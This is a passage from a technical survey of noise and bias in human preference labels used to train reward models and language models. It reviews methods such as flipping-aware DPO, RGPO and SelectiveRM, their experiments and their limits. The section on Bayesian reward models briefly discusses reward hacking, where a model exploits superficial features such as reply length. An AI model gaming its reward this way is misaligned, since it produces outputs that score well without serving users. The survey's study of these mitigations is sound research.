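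Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, they construct a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but the squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible. This person is especially likely to take exactly the recorded actions. An example would be a driver who favours an angle of 12.41 degrees over 12.40 and 12.42 for no reason, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

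They also prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations she encounters. The result requires the logarithm of every choice probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. Many simulated biases satisfied this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, some of which used real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the inferred reward.

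The bound is looser when c is small. For one comparison under the logistic curve, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. The curvature is 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so the bound is about 43 times looser at the larger gap. Suppose a user lapses on 2% of questions and the learner's model leaves out lapses. With unlimited answers about a single pair, the learner would estimate a gap of 2 as 1.93, but a gap of 6 as 4.4. Lapses also violate the condition at large gaps, where the log-probability of choosing the worse option levels off instead of continuing to fall.

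### Why some errors average out

Suppose annotators compare a short reply with a long one, and 55% of careful judgements favour the short reply. In one crowd, a fifth of answers are random clicks, so the short reply wins 0.8 × 55% + 10% = 54% of the time. In another, a fifth of answers go to the long reply because the annotators skimmed both and took length as a sign of effort, so the short reply wins 0.8 × 55% = 44% of the time. The table shows how often the short reply gets a majority.

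| Number of answers | A fifth are random clicks | A fifth go to the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 44% |
| 100 | 76% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

More answers average out random errors but make the learner more confident in systematic ones. Random errors still shrink the estimated utility gap from 0.20 to 0.16, but they don't change the ranking. The bias towards length reverses the ranking, giving an estimate of −0.24.

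Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that if a fraction f of answers come from a process that shifts the probability of a choice by δ, the average probability shifts by fδ, however many answers there are. They also calculate how such a shift affects a language model trained on the learned reward. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and the bias changes the reward gap between two replies by Δ, the odds between them change by a factor of exp(Δ/λ). In the example, Δ is 0.44 in favour of the long reply, so with λ = 1 its odds are 1.6 times what they should be, and with λ = 0.1 they are 83 times.

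Modelling length as a source of bias would fix this example, but as with the colourful pictures on search pages, we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether length misleads the annotators or is something they like. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and solving it also requires an assumption or evidence from outside the comparisons. For instance, a researcher could pay some annotators to read both replies slowly and see whether the preference for length disappears.

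### Errors that depend on the options

To test methods for removing wrong answers, researchers often flip a fixed share of answers at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) instead lets the flip rate depend on the two options being compared. In the main experiments, simulated robots learned to walk or run from comparisons of short movements. The teacher, a computer program that knew the true rewards, made no errors apart from the flips. One rule flipped more answers when the two movements were similar. Another, margin-dependent noise, flipped the answers for the pairs that the learner's current reward model scored most alike. A hybrid rule combined the two.

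The main learner was RIME, a method designed for noisy preferences. It keeps answers that are close to its own predictions and reverses those that are very far from them. This suits random flips, many of which affect questions that are easy for the reward model, better than margin-dependent noise, where a wrong answer about two movements with nearly equal scores is still close to the prediction. The table gives the robots' average scores when 30% of answers were wrong.

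| Where the errors fell | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with close predicted scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid of the two | 369 | 295 | 156 |

The two-legged walker did better with errors on similar movements than with random errors. Li and colleagues suggest that such errors can be fairly harmless because similar movements have similar rewards, but the other two robots did worse with them under all three rules. Across the eight kinds of structured noise, the robots scored lower than with random flips in 20 of 24 cases when 10% of answers were wrong, but in only 11 of 24 when 20% were wrong. Each score is an average of only five runs, and scores often varied by more than 100 points between runs. The results show that where errors occur can matter as much as how many there are, but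 not that structured noise is always worse.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME, which tries to filter out wrong answers, with three methods that don't. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases for the cheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for the quadruped, which casts doubt on filtering as a general remedy.

Li and colleagues found similar errors, which nobody had programmed, when they used vision-language models as teachers. In a task where the learner balances a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of comparisons wrong, mostly when the images were similar. Its learner still scored −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 for a learner given 46% random errors. The middle-sized model got only 7% of comparisons wrong, but its learner scored −158, compared with −22 for one given 7% random errors. Li and colleagues ran each test of the larger models only once. In a harder football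 task, the models got 30% to 46% of comparisons wrong and no learner solved the task.

### Estimating the curve instead of assuming it

Economists have known since the 1980s how to estimate the link function along with the utilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, extends this approach to language models. The method assumes only that

P(reply 1 over reply 0) = Ψ(r(x, reply 1) − r(x, reply 0)),

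where x is the prompt, r is the reward and Ψ is an unknown increasing curve.

Kallus aims to find the best policy, meaning the language model with the highest average reward among those that stay within a set distance of a reference model. For the usual measure of distance, the best policy π satisfies

r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Any candidate policy therefore implies a reward gap between any two replies to the same prompt, up to the factor λ, because the term that depends only on the prompt x cancels. The unknown curve absorbs λ, so the learner can search for the policy whose implied gaps best fit the answers under some increasing curve, without fitting a separate reward model.

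This determines the reward only up to a positive multiple and a separate constant for each prompt. Neither affects the best policy, because the distance limit fixes how strongly the policy responds to the reward. An unknown curve can stretch the gaps without changing their order, but the stretched gaps must still add up, as in the test for lapses. For example, cubing gaps of 1, 1 and 2 gives 1, 1 and 8, which no utilities can produce. If prompts have at least three possible replies and the gaps vary enough, only multiplying all the gaps by a constant keeps them consistent, so the unknown curve adds no further ambiguity.

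The crucial assumption is that one curve applies to every prompt and every pair of replies. Some kinds of noise satisfy it without extra modelling. A lapse rate that everyone shares only changes the curve's shape. If users have the same utilities but different positive βs, and the system assigns questions at random, the average of their curves is also a single increasing curve. But errors that are more common for similar options, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, require different curves for different pairs. So do Thurstone's specimens, whose perceived quality fluctuated by different amounts.

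Kallus considers dropping the common curve and assuming only that the better reply wins more than half the time. The answers then show which of two replies is better, but not by how much. Many different rewards give the same ranking, and outside simple linear models it is doubtful that the data could determine the best policy.

A flexible curve also doesn't protect against systematic bias. If annotators' choices depend on quality plus a bonus for length, one curve fits those choices perfectly, and the method learns to reward length.

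Kallus tested three ways to fit the model. PSPO finds the best increasing curve for each candidate policy. OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the answers to pairs with similar implied gaps. A reward and its negative fit equally well under this method, so OSPO sets the sign afterwards by checking whether larger implied gaps go with more wins. RSPO doesn't need a curve, because it compares pairs with each other and favors policies that give larger gaps to the pairs where reply 1 won. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons but assumes the logistic curve.

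In the most distorted simulation, the better option won 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. A logistic learner would estimate the second gap to be more than eleven times as large as the first. With 1,000 comparisons per run, all the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As the curve became more distorted, DPO got steadily worse, and so did RSPO, because its practical version uses a logistic loss. PSPO hardly changed but was less accurate to begin with, and OSPO did best throughout.

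A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, gave a similar pattern, except that RSPO was the most stable of the three new methods. Another model supplied the rewards, and Kallus used a chosen curve to generate the answers from those rewards. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can work when the curve is distorted, but it doesn't show how distorted people's curves are or whether everyone has the same curve.

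### Raters whose preferences shift

Both fixed and flexible curves assume a stable preference beneath the noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk question this for paid annotators. They write the reward as r(x, y | s), where s is the rater's state while she works. A reward model trained on everyone's answers then learns an average over states. They hypothesize that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort over replies that move on to advice.

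If a fifth of answers come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting reply, a comforting reply that would otherwise tie wins 53% of the time. Shared working conditions would also make raters' answers less independent. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their answers carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the bias. These numbers are illustrative. The paper contains no data on raters, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing replies.

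The hypothesis is testable, though, if a company records who answered and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether a rater's preferences drift during a session or change after many distressing prompts, and whether raters shift together when working conditions change. If preferences stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less plausible. Outsiders can run only a weaker test. They can give public models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how much the replies offer comfort. This might reveal the predicted style, but it wouldn't show whether raters' stress caused it.

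If the drift is real, a noise model could include hours worked as a feature, much as FactorBT includes an option's position on the screen. Someone would still have to decide which of a rater's states shows what people want. A stressed rater's preference for comforting replies may be a poor guide to which replies are good in general, yet still reflect what a stressed user would like.

### Answers without a preference

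Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators have no preference. Survey researchers call answers from such people "non-attitudes". Political scientists found decades ago that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the question's wording can determine their answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, where annotators rated replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of an identical prompt and reply differed by at least 15 points. One annotator, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences formed on the spot, and attributed most of the rest to errors such as careless reading. These percentages describe only ratings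 that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also relied partly on whether the content gave people any basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency about generic content counted as a non-attitude.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

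A pure non-attitude does little harm in comparisons. Someone with no preference picks each reply about half the time, as if the two were tied, and any of the noise models above can represent that. Preferences that depend on wording are harder to handle, because everyone who sees the same wording may lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models could fit such patterns, but they object that a single noise model would still blur the difference between answers that contain no information about values and answers that are informative only for a particular wording.

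Ghafouri and colleagues propose building checks into the data. Repeating a question in a later session can reveal non-attitudes, rewording it can reveal preferences formed on the spot, and swapping the order of the options can reveal careless answering. These checks compare each person's answers with her own, so a minority taste doesn't count as noise. But they don't reveal when annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from one another, if each annotator is consistent. Researchers would have to find those differences by interviewing annotators or comparing answer patterns across groups. Checking everything would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of repeated questions.

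Filtering annotators by consistency can change the results considerably. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't neutral noise, but the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter would also tend to keep the strictest annotators. Whether such filtering improves reward models remains untested.

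## Estimating noise when training language models

Errors in human comparisons affect every later stage of training a language model. Liu and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, in which developers fine-tune the model on example replies, fit a reward model to annotators' choices, and then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. They fit the reward model by maximising the average of log L(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which assumes β = 1 for every annotator and no lapses. The last stage can then favour replies that score highly only because of labelling errors. DPO uses the same logistic likelihood but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, so the errors affect the language model directly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a language model's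 win rate by 30%.

Most public datasets contain one label per pair of replies and don't identify the annotator, which makes the noise hard to estimate. Suppose the label for a pair would favour the first reply 70% of the time. Careful annotators could prefer that reply 70% of the time if no labels are flipped, 90% if a quarter are flipped, or even 10% if three quarters are flipped. With only one label per pair, the learner also has to estimate the 70% from similar pairs. Annotator identities would let it compare one person's answers across many pairs, and repeated labels would show how often people disagree about the same pair. Without either, it has to rely on assumptions about where errors occur.

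### Noise rates in public datasets

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
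| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The percentages come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab normally compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on that example, and flags the example if the classifier predicts a different label with more than its usual confidence for that label. The percentages therefore measure how often labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, and some of those conflicts may come from real disagreement or from the classifier's own mistakes.

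The format of the data probably explains part of the difference between datasets. The three with low rates contain ratings of single replies for qualities such as helpfulness or severity of harm, while HH-RLHF contains choices between two replies. Pan and colleagues' method scores one reply at a time, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the 161,000 training pairs that *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports for HH-RLHF. This suggests that each pair became two samples, one labelled good and the other bad. If so, a poor reply would have been labelled "good" whenever an annotator correctly preferred it to a worse one.

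This effect can be large. Suppose annotators always pick the better reply, and a classifier is given the exact quality of one reply but no information about the alternative. If the qualities of the two replies are independent and normally distributed, the classifier's best predictions will conflict with 25% of the labels. If their correlation is 0.8, because some prompts are much harder than others, the predictions will conflict with 40%. Cleanlab's rule is stricter than this, but the calculation shows that error-free comparisons can look very noisy.

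Labels can be wrong even when the estimated noise rate is low. If most annotators favour long replies, the classifier will learn to favour them too, and Cleanlab may flag the labels from the few annotators who judged the content.

*RLTHF* (2025) gives a lower figure for HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with 25% of them. The figure for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, was 20%. Reversing the labels that the reward model disagreed with before DPO improved the resulting language model, which suggests that many of them were unhelpful. The annotators weren't necessarily careless, though, because under the Bradley-Terry model they pick the lower-scoring reply 25% of the time when the utility gap is 1.1. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found noise rates above 20%.

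Having someone else relabel the data gives better evidence of label noise than a classifier trained on the same labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For HH-RLHF that would be about 8,000 pairs, enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within one percentage point. That rate still wouldn't show who was right, or whether the original annotator had a stable preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

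### Reliability of each annotator

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets with several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses its 10,461 comparisons, which 227 annotators labelled, to test a method called RGPO. RGPO applies Dawid and Skene's model with three categories: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they are tied.

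1. Use EM to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and the probability of each true category for every pair.
2. Give each pair its most probable category, and discard the ties.
3. Set each annotator's reliability to the average of the diagonal of her matrix, which is her average accuracy across the three categories.
4. For each remaining pair, ignore votes for a tie and weight the others by reliability. If a share P of the weighted vote favours the first reply, multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(1 + tanh(1 − h(P))), where h is the entropy in bits.

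The last step has a mild effect. Suppose two annotators with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.65 prefer one reply, and a third with a reliability of 0.5 prefers the other. The pair gets a weight of 0.59, compared with 0.54 if all three votes counted equally. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, and an evenly split one still gets 0.5.

Huang and colleagues added no artificial errors. They fine-tuned two open models with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, using labels either from a simple vote or from RGPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length. In this benchmark, a language model compares the replies with those of an older GPT-4 model.

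| Training method on MultiPref | Llama-3-8B, vote | Llama-3-8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 73.09% | 80.05% |
| IPO | 42.04% | 42.94% | 54.56% | 55.82% |

Most gains were between one and three percentage points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, four of the six scores rose and two fell slightly.

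Most of the benefit came from the new labels. For Llama with DPO, the labels alone raised the win rate by 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 for the weights alone. RGPO also classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under the simple vote, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. Discarding the pairs that annotators had marked as least certain helped much less, giving a win rate of 36.08%.

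The reliability estimates are less convincing. Most annotators with very low scores had labelled only a few pairs, and a hierarchical model would have pulled their estimates towards the average. RGPO also assumes one true preference per pair, so, like Crowd-BT, it can rate annotators with unusual tastes as unreliable.

A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in its list of annotations as one annotator. They found systematic differences between positions, but a position may combine annotations from many people. In the case with the largest gain, Llama's raw win rate fell from 31.6% to 12.3% under SimPO with a simple vote, but only to 25.6% under RGPO.

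RGPO finishes estimating reliability before it trains the language model, so the model's predictions can't help identify mistaken labels. *RE-PO* (2025) instead uses a form of EM to update a reliability estimate for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators during training, much as Crowd-BT estimates annotator reliability together with item scores. The win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. Most annotators had high estimated reliability, but the method reduced the influence of a sizeable minority.

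### A flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware DPO doesn't need annotator identities, because it assumes that the chance of a flip, ε, depends on the replies:

ε = L(ω·h).

Here h is a list of features of the pair of replies, and ω is the list of their weights. The features are the average and the difference of the two replies' lengths, log-probabilities under the language model, and implied rewards. Long or unusual replies, for instance, may be harder to judge.

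The likelihood is the flip model from crowdsourcing, with a separate ε for each pair. If p is the policy's current probability for the recorded choice, the method multiplies the usual DPO update by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

This is the weight w from the lapse model, with q = 1 − 2ε. A label that is very unlikely under the policy therefore has little effect. If ε is above one half, the update treats the label as reversed.

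Training alternates between the language model and the flip model. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the flip model first trains on the predictions of a language model early in its training. In a test with 20% flipped labels, leaving out this warm-up lowered accuracy from at least 97% to between 77% and 85%.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds the right policy if the flip probabilities are correct, and that it finds the right flip model if the policy is correct. Neither result covers the realistic case, where both are unknown. As the 70% example shows, we can't use the data alone to separate flips from careful annotators' preferences for a given pair, so the method relies on the assumption that ε depends on a few features in a simple way.

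Most experiments used labels with injected errors. A randomly chosen logistic model, tuned to flip the desired share of labels, gave each pair a flip probability, and the label was reversed whenever that probability exceeded 0.8. The baselines were DPO, SimPO and three versions of DPO designed for noisy labels. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small model, ranked two UltraFeedback replies correctly.

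| Labels flipped | DPO | Best rival | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

Larger models gave similar results. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best rival.

These tests suit the method unusually well. The flips followed the kind of logistic rule the method assumes, and they depended strongly on length, the only feature the learner used in these runs. The learner's predicted flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. Accuracy was higher with 30% of labels flipped than with 10%, perhaps because more flips made the rule easier to learn. Kallus's method couldn't represent such flips because it assumes one unknown curve for all pairs. However, people's errors may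 not follow such a simple logistic rule.

The runs without added flips are more informative about natural noise. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was about five points higher than DPO's, but the win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO. On HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF that replaces the replies annotators preferred with higher-quality ones, the win rate was 88.7%, against 87.0% for DPO. Each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, so both differences could be chance. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so any errors found there are mostly a language model's.

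### Leaving out labels that don't fit

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, leaves out a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst with the labels of similar replies. It doesn't estimate who made errors or how likely each label is to be wrong.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. Here one set contains the observed labels rᵢ and the other the reward model's predictions r̂ⱼ. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

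|zᵢ − zⱼ|² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a frozen numerical summary of the prompt and reply, and ℓ measures the difference between label and prediction. A label is cheap to match if the model predicts something close to it for the same reply or a similar one. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ, trains the reward model on the matched labels, and repeats the matching as the predictions improve.

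Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimated noise rate. On HH-RLHF, the method would therefore discard 39% of the labels, many of which may be correct.

The experiments used the three datasets with low estimated noise, but not HH-RLHF or SHP. They converted the ratings into good or bad labels and reversed 20% of the training labels. A small network on top of a frozen language model then predicted the labels. The method reduced mean squared error on clean test data from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other methods for noisy labels scored 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, respectively. Most of the improvement remained when the cost function ignored the similarity between replies, so discarding poorly fitting labels accounted for most of it.

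Training Qwen2.5-7B with the resulting rewards raised its safety score from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, and by three to five points on two other tests.

Pan and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that errors are equally common on all examples with the same label, but the noise they injected fits that assumption. They acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, it may fail if annotators share a preference for long replies, because wrong labels would then agree with the labels of similar replies. The method could also discard the answers of a minority who disagree with most people about a certain kind of reply.

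### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Some systematic errors are recognisable from the answer itself. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects such a bias, and then set

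β = L(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ determines where β starts to fall, and k determines how steeply it falls. Horter and colleagues chose both values using validation questions with known answers. D depends on the reply the person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps a high β.

The tests used simulated annotators and questions that each have a correct answer and a typical biased one. In the main test, the annotators chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. When the estimated gap between the two is near zero, an answer moves the estimate in proportion to its β, so the correct answer can end up with the higher estimated value only if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer.

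CogBias, the larger dataset, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Mistral-7B gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after training with β = 1, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. Other fixed values of β didn't help, since they only rescale the rewards. With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, accuracy was 47.9% for β = 1 and 82.7% for the adjusted β. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the adjusted β did better than a fixed β but not significantly better than the untrained model.

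The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Results improved by more than 80 points over training with a fixed β for the 21 biases on which the judge's accuracy exceeded 85%, but by at most one point for the four on which it was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples per bias to reverse the judge's scores where they pointed the wrong way.

No positive β can describe annotators who usually choose the wrong answer. The method gives less weight to suspect answers, which it identifies using the judge. The baselines don't include a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear how much the human labels contributed. Many comparisons of chatbot replies also have no correct answer, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

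### Bayesian reward models

Another group of methods estimates how uncertain the reward is, mostly without modelling annotators. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r(x, y) = θ(x, y)·Φ,

where θ describes how strongly each of many hidden factors is present in a reply, and Φ gives the value of each factor. All the entries are positive or zero, with Gamma priors that push most of them towards zero. This is meant to stop the model from relying on superficial features such as length.

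The posterior has no simple form, so the method approximates it with variational inference. A language model takes the prompt and reply and outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution for each entry of θ. Φ also has Weibull distributions, and training maximises a version of the evidence lower bound. The method samples from these approximating distributions but does not use MCMC, and it learns a single estimate for each of the language model's billions of weights.

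Duan and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 40,000 comparisons. Their method raised accuracy over Bradley-Terry from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out data and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. The gain was only half a point, from 93.1% to 93.6%, when they refined a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model on higher-quality data. They also injected label noise at rates from 10% to 40%. At 40%, their method improved on Bradley-Terry by up to 16.7% and did about as well as Bradley-Terry did with 10% to 20% noise.

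The model is robust to noise but doesn't estimate it. It has no β, lapse rate or flip rate, and it treats all annotators alike. The spread of θ is weak evidence of how often annotators err, because only the prior keeps that spread from shrinking to zero. Training averages log L(d) over draws of the reward gap d, and because log L is concave, a wider spread around the same mean lowers the average.

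Others approximate the posterior for a small part of the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace method to a final layer of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and uses the uncertainty to choose which replies people should compare. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the Laplace method to LoRA adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to a network for fine-tuning. The paper's own model uses variational inference to adjust the reward to a few example choices. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods for estimating reward uncertainty and finds that the network's size and starting weights had the most meaningful effect on performance.

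*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to joint inference because it estimates people's rationality together with a shared reward. It gives confidence intervals instead of a posterior. For one pair of replies, the interval for the difference in reward was −1.14 to 1.18, so the data didn't show which was better, while for another pair it was 0.38 to 2.71. The method also uses this uncertainty to choose among 128 replies to the same prompt.

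### How far joint inference has gone

These methods and the personalised reward models described earlier each address part of the problem, but none of them computes a joint posterior over each user's noise and preferences.

| Method | Noise | Preferences | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO and *RE-PO* | Estimated for each annotator | Shared | Single estimate |
| Flipping-aware DPO | Estimated for each pair | Shared | Single estimate |
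| SelectiveRM | Total share set in advance | Shared | Single estimate |
| Adjusted β for biases | Judged by a language model for each answer | Shared | Single estimate |
| Non-negative reward model | Not modelled separately | Shared | Approximate posterior |
| PReF | Only through the length of the user's weights | Estimated for each user | Single estimate |

*Users as Annotators* also estimates each user's attentiveness, but trains a shared model.

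The best evidence from natural noise comes from MultiPref's 227 annotators, where modelling reliability usually raised win rates by a few points. This supports the reliability estimates only indirectly, because a method can improve training by discarding difficult pairs even if its estimates are wrong. Most of the larger gains come from experiments where researchers injected or simulated the errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026), another method for correcting labels, also injects noise, swapping the labels in up to 30% of pairs completely at random. Such tests show whether a method can correct a known kind of error, but not whether real annotators make that kind of error.

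Suitable data are a bigger obstacle than computation. If a frozen network reduced each reply to ten shared scores, giving every MultiPref annotator ten weights and a lapse rate would create about 2,500 unknowns. The Gibbs sampler derived earlier could estimate them on an ordinary computer, though it would ignore uncertainty about the network itself. The data would need to include annotator identities, repeated questions, and some pairs with an obvious answer. Putting different people's utilities on one scale would also require outside information, such as the quality thresholds that Fang and colleagues propose.
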